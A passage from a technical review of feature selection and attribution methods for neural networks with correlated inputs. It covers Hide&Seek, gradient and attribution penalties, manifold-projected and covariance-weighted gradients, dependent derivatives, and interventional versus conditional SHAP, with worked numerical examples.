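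*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead selects different inputs for each case. It trains one network to choose inputs and another to predict from them, with random values replacing the unselected inputs. The paper tests this on labels generated from known formulas, first with independent inputs and then with highly correlated records of credit-card bills and payments. In some formulas, an additional input determines which of two rules applies. The table gives the percentage of true inputs that Hide&Seek found and the percentage of its selected inputs that were false.

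| Formula | Independent inputs: found / false | Credit data: found / false |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 |
| Sum of four squares | 100 / 0 | 67 / 26 |
| Sum of four other terms | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Product or squares | 99 / 4 | 87 / 34 |
| Product or other terms | 97 / 3 | 96 / 28 |
| Squares or other terms | 98 / 4 | 87 / 39 |

Correlation is probably not the only cause of the drop, since the credit records also have different distributions from the independent inputs, which were normally distributed. INVASE, an older method of the same type, still found all the inputs in the sum of four squares from the credit records, without any false ones. The ordinary lasso failed on the product even with independent inputs, because neither input has any covariance with their product.

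A short list from such a method can also leave out an input that the model uses. INVASE replaces unselected inputs with zero, so the predicting network can learn to treat the zero as a signal. On independent inputs, INVASE marked the input that determines the rule as important in only about 51% of cases, although it matters in all of them. Hide&Seek largely avoids this problem because its random replacements are hard to distinguish from real values.

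In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) select inputs without gradient-based training. They note that many different first-layer weights can give the same function, since later layers can undo any invertible mixing of the first layer's units. An input whose weights are all zero still has zero weights after such mixing, so the set of inputs can be identified even when the weights cannot. They prove that their method finds the right set with enough data. However, for normally distributed inputs the method multiplies the data by Σ⁻¹. With the 200 equally correlated inputs, the terms it averages are therefore about 20 times as noisy as with uncorrelated inputs, so the same precision takes about 400 times as many cases. If two inputs are identical, the set cannot be identified either.

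### Penalizing gradients and attributions

A gradient penalty lets a network read every input but discourages it from responding to many of them at once. In 2017, Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO*, added to the usual error a multiple of

|∂h/∂x₁| + … + |∂h/∂xₙ|

where h is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted class probabilities. If h were linear, its gradient would be its list of weights and this would be exactly the lasso penalty, with the same arbitrary choice between near-duplicates. In a nonlinear network, different inputs can have large gradients in different cases.

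Ross and colleagues counted the inputs whose gradients were at least a tenth as large as the largest. In predictions of death from sepsis, the penalty reduced the average count from 35 to 20 and raised the AUC from 0.708 to 0.827. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For newsgroup posts, with 5,000 words as inputs, the count fell from 4,167 to 35, but the AUC also fell, from 0.900 to 0.820. They concluded that sparsity is probably not a useful assumption for that task. They did not report whether retraining selected the same inputs.

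*TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the gradients of a network's hidden units with respect to the inputs, so that each unit responds to few inputs and different units respond to different ones. This improved predictions on tabular data, but the network as a whole may still use all its inputs, because different units can rely on different near-duplicates.

An input can also have a large effect but a small gradient because of saturation. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore penalize expected gradients, which are integrated gradients averaged over baselines drawn from the data. They call such penalties attribution priors. One of them rewards a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, so that a few inputs receive most of the attribution. They drew 200 random samples of 100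 patients and trained networks on each sample to predict survival over ten years. The Gini prior gave sparser and more accurate models than penalties on weights or gradients did.

For gene data, Erion and colleagues used a prior with the opposite effect:

Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

Here φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known biological connection between genes i and j. They note that without this prior a network may use only one gene from each correlated pathway, whereas the prior spreads credit among related genes. The prior improved predictions of how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, while a prior with randomized connections did no better than none, which is good evidence that the real connections contained useful information. The attributions also matched more known pathways, but this is weaker evidence because the prior is designed to favour that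 pattern.

For two thermometers that always agree, the Gini prior favours attributing everything to one, while a prior that connects them favours an equal split. Both attributions fit the same predictions, so the result depends on the analyst's assumption. Enforcing a prior can also slow training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that training a large image classifier with expected gradients and 32 baselines took about 130 times as long per step as training with its faster method.

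### When a sparse answer is evidence

Suppose three of 200 inputs have equal positive weights, the other 197 are irrelevant, and all correlations are 0.5. The sum in the irrepresentable condition is 1.5/2 = 0.75. With 8,000 cases, noise of variance 1 and α = 0.2, the penalty lowers the estimate of each positive weight by 0.1 and leaves every irrelevant input more than five standard errors below the threshold for selection. If the true weights are well above 0.1, the lasso will almost certainly select exactly those three inputs.

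But a sparse model can also predict well when the true model is not sparse. In the first model of 200 inputs, every input has a weight of 0.005 and all correlations are 0.95. The average of any ten inputs explains 99.5% of the variance of that model's output. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose the ten, and all of them work equally well. If a lasso selects ten inputs, those ten matter no more to the model than the other 190. The selection may still be useful for saving money by measuring fewer inputs.

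An analyst can help distinguish these cases by deleting the selected inputs and refitting the model. In the example with three true inputs, the remaining 197 can explain only about 75% of the variance that the three produced. In the example with 200 equal weights, any ten of the remaining 190 inputs again explain 99.5%.

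## Derivatives that let correlated inputs move together

Sparse methods divide credit among near-duplicate inputs by leaving most of them out. An analyst can instead keep every input and use derivatives that let the others move with the one being varied, roughly as they do in the data.

Most of these methods are designed to give the same scores to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. A method that does this cannot show which of two thermometers a model uses if their readings always match.

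### Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues, who proved that the off-manifold part of a gradient can be almost anything, propose removing that part. At each point of the manifold, the tangent space contains the directions in which one can move slightly without leaving the manifold. If q₁, …, qₘ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the projected gradient is

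P∇f = q₁(q₁ᵀ∇f) + … + qₘ(qₘᵀ∇f)

Two models with the same outputs on the manifold have the same derivatives along it, and therefore the same projected gradient.

In the loan example, the original weights on gender, income and taxes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the disguised weights are 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Projection turns both sets into 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034, so gender again has by far the largest weight.

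The split between income and taxes still depends on the units. If the bank recorded taxes in units a tenth of the size, the tax figures would be ten times as large, and the projected weights would be 0.006 for income and 0.024 for taxes. Only their combined effect, 0.1 for each unit of income, would stay the same.

For images, one has to estimate the tangent space. For handwritten digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues fitted an m-dimensional flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder and used the m directions in which its reconstructed image changes most as the compressed code varies. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

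Anders and colleagues had manipulated networks so that their explanations displayed the number 42. After projection, these explanations were similar to those of the original networks. They then trained new networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations, but these attacks were much less successful.

Projection can also serve as a test of existing attribution methods. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how much of an attribution E lies in the tangent space:

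‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

The score is 1 for an attribution along the manifold and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random attribution scores about √(m/n). Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder to generate digits with 1,024 pixels on a 10-dimensional manifold, so that they would know the tangent space exactly. A random attribution for these digits scores about 0.1.

On all six datasets, plain gradients scored above the random level but below integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad. Training the networks to resist small adversarial changes to the images raised the gradient's score. Enlarging the digits to 256 × 256 pixels added off-manifold directions but no new information, and it lowered the scores of all four methods.

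Participants in a user study found the tangent part of an attribution more structured than the perpendicular part. In some cases the tangent part also made sense. For an image of a 3, it gave negative scores to the regions that would turn the 3 into an 8 if filled in. But a structured appearance is weak evidence that an attribution is right because, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, the tangent part of any attribution looks structured, even if the attribution is random.

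The result also depends on how many dimensions the analyst keeps. In the 200-input example, keeping only the direction in which all inputs rise together would give every input a projected weight of 0.005 in both models. If the second model had generated the target, this would remove a real difference between the two halves of the inputs. Keeping all 200 directions would leave the gradients unchanged.

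### A correction for DNA sequences

Sometimes the input encoding fixes a constraint exactly, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Networks that process DNA usually represent each position with four inputs, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. In this one-hot encoding, the input for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0, so the four inputs always add up to 1.

Suppose a linear model has weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 at some position. A second model has weights of 5, 3, 3 and 3 and an intercept that is lower by 2. The two models give the same output for every sequence, yet gradient times input assigns 3 to an A in the first and 5 in the second. Majdandzic and colleagues proposed a correction for networks of this kind, which subtracts the average of the four derivatives at each position:

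∂f/∂x_A − ¼(∂f/∂x_A + ∂f/∂x_C + ∂f/∂x_G + ∂f/∂x_T)

This is the tangent projection for inputs that add up to 1. In both models, A now has a score of 1.5 and the other letters have −0.5 each. The difference of 2 is how much the output falls when a mutation replaces A with another letter.

In a nonlinear network, the correction removes only part of the arbitrariness. No sequence contains half an A, so the data do not constrain the model's slopes between 0 and 1. Adding 4x_A(1 − x_A) to the first model does not change its output for any real sequence, but it lowers the derivative for A by 4 wherever A is present. The corrected score for A then falls from 1.5 to −1.5. Replacing the letter and running the model again avoids this problem, because the output falls by 2 with or without the added term.

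### Multiplying the gradient by the covariance

The covariance-weighted gradient, Σ∇f, multiplies the gradient's component along each principal direction of the data by the variance in that direction, whereas projection either keeps a component or discards it. Low-variance directions therefore count for little. The entry for a given input is the sum of the partial derivatives for all the inputs, each multiplied by that input's covariance with the given one.

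In the first model of 200 inputs, every weight is 0.005, and multiplying by Σ gives every input a covariance-weighted value of 190.05 × 0.005 = 0.950. The second model adds 0.05 to half of the weights and subtracts 0.05 from the rest. These changes lie in a direction with variance 0.05, so multiplying by Σ shrinks them to ±0.05 × 0.05 = ±0.0025. The covariance-weighted values are therefore 0.953 for one half and 0.948 for the other, which is within 0.3% of the first model's values, although half of the raw weights have the opposite sign.

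Covariance weighting reduces sampling error in the same way. With 8,000 cases and noise of variance 1, the standard error of each raw weight in the first model was ten times the weight's true value. The standard error of a covariance-weighted value is about 0.011, or 1.2% of its true value.

For a linear model, Σw is the covariance of each input with the output. This is the Pattern method that did well in the simulations with suppressor variables. The method comes from brain research, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how a hidden brain signal appears in each measurement channel, while a backward model combines the channels to recover the signal. A classifier's weights belong to a backward model, and multiplying them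 by Σ converts them into the pattern of a forward model.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases. A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs the pattern, because a classifier can give large weights to channels that contain none of the signal. A device that helps a paralysed patient communicate can use the weights directly, because it only has to recover the signal accurately. In one of their examples, a classifier subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it. Both periods receive large weights, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the earlier activity contained information about a stimulus that had not yet occurred.

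The same relation holds for nonlinear models if the inputs are Gaussian and one averages the gradient over the data. Let p be the density of the inputs and μ their mean. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives Σ∇p = −(x − μ)p. Substituting this and then integrating by parts yields

Cov(x, f) = ∫(x − μ) f p dx = −Σ ∫ f ∇p dx = Σ ∫ p ∇f dx = Σ E[∇f]

provided that f does not grow too fast. The left-hand side depends only on the model's outputs on realistic inputs, so it is identified. It also changes little between models with similar predictions. If the outputs of two models differ by a quantity with standard deviation δ, the values for an input with variance 1 differ by at most δ.

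The relation can fail for other distributions. If x is uniform between −1 and 1 and f = x³, the covariance is 1/5, but the variance times the average derivative is 1/3. An analyst can still calculate Cov(x, f) from the outputs without using derivatives.

A covariance-weighted gradient can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. If the thermometer readings have variance 1, the model 20 − x₁ has a covariance-weighted gradient of −1 for both thermometers. These values correctly describe how the prediction varies with each reading, but they would mislead an engineer who wants to know what happens when the right thermometer breaks.

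If a model is accurate, an analyst may also learn little about the model itself from the covariances. The errors of the best possible model are uncorrelated with every input, so Cov(xᵢ, f) equals Cov(xᵢ, y), the covariance of the input with the target. An analyst could calculate Cov(xᵢ, y) without training a model.

A small value also does not mean that an input is unimportant. For f = x₁ − x₂ with a correlation of 0.99 between the inputs, the components of the covariance-weighted gradient are only 0.01 and −0.01, although the two inputs completely determine the output.

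### Letting the other inputs adjust

A derivative that lets the other inputs move has to specify how far each one moves. Lamboni (2023), in *Derivative Formulas and Gradient of Functions with Non-Independent Variables*, does this by writing the other inputs as functions of the one that changes. For two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ,

x₂ = ρx₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z

where z is independent of x₁. If x₁ rises slightly and z stays fixed, x₂ rises by ρ times as much. By the chain rule, the "dependent partial derivative" for x₁ is

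∂f/∂x₁ + ρ ∂f/∂x₂

The derivative for x₂ requires a new equation that expresses x₁ in terms of x₂. Rearranging the first equation would not work, because x₁ would then change by 1/ρ for each unit of x₂, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero.

Lamboni's example is f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. At the point (1, 0.5), the ordinary partial derivatives are 1.5 and 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the dependent derivatives are 3.3 and 3.35, because the inputs tend to rise together and each dependent derivative includes 0.9 times the other input's partial derivative. With a correlation of zero, the two kinds of derivative are equal.

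For any number of Gaussian inputs, the dependent derivative for input i works out as

(Σ∇f)ᵢ / Σᵢᵢ

which is the covariance-weighted gradient divided by the variance of the input. This settles the ambiguity in Poonen's example, where the derivative was 4 or 5 depending on which variable adjusted. Here all the others adjust, by amounts that the distribution determines. Lamboni describes these derivatives as free of additional assumptions, but they do require the joint distribution of the inputs. With three or more non-Gaussian inputs, one must also choose an order in which to write the equations, and this order can affect the result.

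Dependent derivatives can also handle dependence that correlations miss. Lamboni takes three normally distributed inputs and keeps only the cases in which x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is at most c. For f = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the ordinary derivative in x₁ is 2x₁, but the dependent one is

2x₁ · [1 − (x₂² + x₃²)/(c − x₁²)]

At (1, 1, 1) with c = 4, the ordinary derivative is 2 and the dependent one is 0.67. The dependent derivative is smaller because increasing x₁ narrows the range of the other two inputs. With c = 3, the point lies on the boundary and the dependent derivative is zero. The three inputs are uncorrelated by symmetry, so multiplying the gradient by their covariance matrix would only rescale it.

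Lamboni also defines a "gradient" for dependent inputs, intended for approximating and optimizing functions. It is a poor measure of importance because it magnifies the component that the data determine least. For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, it multiplies the component along their shared direction by 0.25 and the component along their difference by 10,000.

Weather forecasters use both kinds of derivative. They may want to know how tomorrow's air pressure over a city depends on today's atmosphere, which a forecasting model represents by a huge number of correlated values. Adjoint sensitivity is the ordinary gradient of the forecast, and running a linearized version of the model backwards gives all the partial derivatives at once. For ensemble sensitivity, forecasters run the model from many slightly different starting states and regress the forecast on each starting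 value separately. The slope is

Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(xᵢ)

If the forecast responds almost linearly to these small differences, the slope equals the dependent derivative. Ancell and Hakim drew this parallel in 2007. Adjoint sensitivity describes the effect of warming one patch of air and changing nothing else, whereas ensemble sensitivity includes the changes in pressure, wind and neighbouring temperatures that usually accompany the warming. Ensemble sensitivity is useful for deciding where to take an extra measurement, since a reading at one place also improves the estimates for places correlated with it. But an ensemble of 50 forecasts gives noisy slopes. Even if a starting value were unrelated to the forecast, the correlation between them in the ensemble would typically be about 0.14 in size.

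### Training for identifiable attributions

*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) changes both how the network is trained and how its attributions are calculated. Its method, xCEBRA, uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar internal codes to related cases and different codes to unrelated ones. xCEBRA adds a regularization penalty during training, then calculates attributions with a new technique, the Inverted Neuron Gradient.

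The theoretical result concerns the Jacobian of the process that generated the data. This table of partial derivatives shows how each observed value responds to each hidden factor, much like the pattern of a forward model. For the two thermometers, the hidden factor is the air temperature. Both readings respond to it, so both entries in the table are nonzero, and credit does not have to be divided between the readings.

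Schneider and colleagues claim that their method has "favorable properties for identifying the Jacobian matrix", and on synthetic data it reliably approximated which entries were zero. The resulting map shows which inputs are connected to which factors but does not rank the inputs by the size of their effects. The method is designed for time series, and an earlier version, *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, specifies training data with continuous target labels.

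Any guarantee of this kind also holds only if the data can distinguish the hidden factors. If two factors always rise and fall together, no training method can determine which of them changed a reading. The result also depends on training the network in this way, so an analyst cannot apply it to an ordinary classifier already in use.

### True to the model or true to the data

Much of the debate over these methods is about whether to use interventional SHAP, which ignores the correlations between known and unknown inputs, or conditional SHAP, which accounts for them. Chen and colleagues call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data".

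*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* makes a causal argument for the interventional version. It separates the properties of an object, such as the actual temperature outside, from the numbers someone enters into a program. Only the entered numbers cause the program's output. Setting one by hand does not change the others, so the unknown inputs should keep their usual distribution. This argument requires no assumptions about causes in the outside world, and it is convincing if the question is what the program does.

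The paper's experiments add little support. In one, the researchers repeatedly picked four of 561 features from smartphone recordings at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared both versions of SHAP with the correct contributions. Interventional SHAP did better, but the researchers had defined an input's correct contribution as its weight times its deviation from the mean, which is the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model. Conditional SHAP was therefore bound to look worse when the inputs were correlated.

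Conditional SHAP moves credit between correlated inputs even when the model uses both. Chen and colleagues consider the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with each input having mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are independent, both versions of SHAP give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional scores become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.99, these scores are almost equal, although the weight on x₃ is 1.5 times the weight on x₂.

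Chen and colleagues favour this sharing in biological discovery, where many models may fit equally well and the particular one a researcher trained is of little interest. In their leukaemia experiment, applying interventional SHAP to an elastic net, which already shares weight among correlated genes, identified the true genes about as well as applying conditional SHAP to a lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas computing conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. An analyst can therefore build the sharing into either the explanation or the model, but either way it is an assumption about genes that the data cannot separate.

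They also suggest using conditional SHAP to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers left out. They note that simpler checks, such as calculating correlations, can do the same.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes a strong argument against changing inputs independently. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then depends on how the model extrapolates to cases absent from its training data.

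Hooker and Mentch measured the effect by generating a target from ten inputs with known weights. The first five each had a weight of 1, and the first two of these had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks with 2,000 cases, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models gave the correct ranking. The distortion therefore required both correlated inputs and a flexible model, whose behaviour away from the data could differ from the true formula.

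A simpler simulation showed how this happens. The target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the data, the random forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one input was high and the other low, they also depended on x₂. Neural networks trained on different samples disagreed strongly in those corners.

A derivative calculated at a real data point can still extrapolate if it changes the inputs in a direction in which the data don't vary. The gradient of the disguised loan model is arbitrary even at a real applicant's data, because it describes a change in income without a change in taxes. Hooker and Mentch think that derivatives calculated at real data points do not suffer from extrapolation, but this is true only of the points themselves.

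They recommend redrawing an input from its distribution given the others, or retraining the model without it. For a linear model, the redrawing method gives an average importance of

2wⱼ² · Var(xⱼ | the other inputs)

which becomes small when the other inputs predict xⱼ well. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when the researchers shuffled it and measured the drop in a random forest's accuracy. It ranked low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other inputs could replace it.

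Methods that account for the correlations can thus disagree with one another. The table gives scores for the model 20 − x₁ when the two thermometers always agree, their readings have variance 1, and today's reading is one degree below average.

| Method | Left thermometer (used) | Right thermometer (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 |
| Interventional SHAP | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffling one input | 2 | 0 |
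| Projected gradient | −½ | −½ |
| Covariance-weighted gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Dependent derivative | −1 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | ½ | ½ |
| Redrawing one input given the other | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods identify the thermometer that the model uses. The other five treat the thermometers alike, but they measure different things. The covariance-weighted gradient and the dependent derivative measure how the prediction varies with each reading, so they assign the full effect to each thermometer. The projected gradient and conditional SHAP divide one effect between the two. Redrawing measures what a reading adds once the other is known, which is nothing for either thermometer. Calling a method "true to the data" therefore doesn't fully describe what it measures.

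Each side of the dispute is right about its own question. The model's arbitrary behaviour away from the data matters to an engineer with a broken sensor, but it is noise to a scientist who wants to learn about genes or the weather. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions of SHAP would agree, but someone would first have to find those factors.

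### Estimating how the inputs vary

To let correlated inputs move together, an analyst needs to know how the others tend to change when one does. Researchers can calculate this exactly in a simulation because they choose the inputs' distribution. Hooker and Mentch warn that an exact calculation will rarely be possible with real data.

Conditional SHAP takes especially heavy computation because it requires the expected output for every subset of known inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Chen and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear model, but still had to use a random sample of the subsets.

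A covariance matrix for 5,000 genes has about 12.5 million distinct entries, far more than 121 tumour samples can determine accurately. Each gene's covariance with the model's output is easier to estimate, because there are only 5,000 of these numbers and they don't require the matrix. These estimates are still noisy. If no genes were related to the output, about five would have a correlation with it above 0.3 in absolute value by chance.

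Tangent spaces are harder to estimate in high dimensions because even the nearest training images may be far away. Better generative models do not necessarily help, since Bordt and colleagues note that the most advanced autoencoders of the time needed almost as many compressed values as there were pixels. Projecting onto the tangent space changes nothing if the estimated manifold has as many dimensions as the image.

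Small errors in the estimate can also bring back the problem that projection is meant to solve. Suppose an auditor of the disguised loan model estimates the tax rate as 0.41 instead of 0.40. The projected weight on income would then be −8.5, which has the wrong sign and is more than nine times as large as the weight on gender. With the same error, the original model's projected weight on income would still be 0.086.
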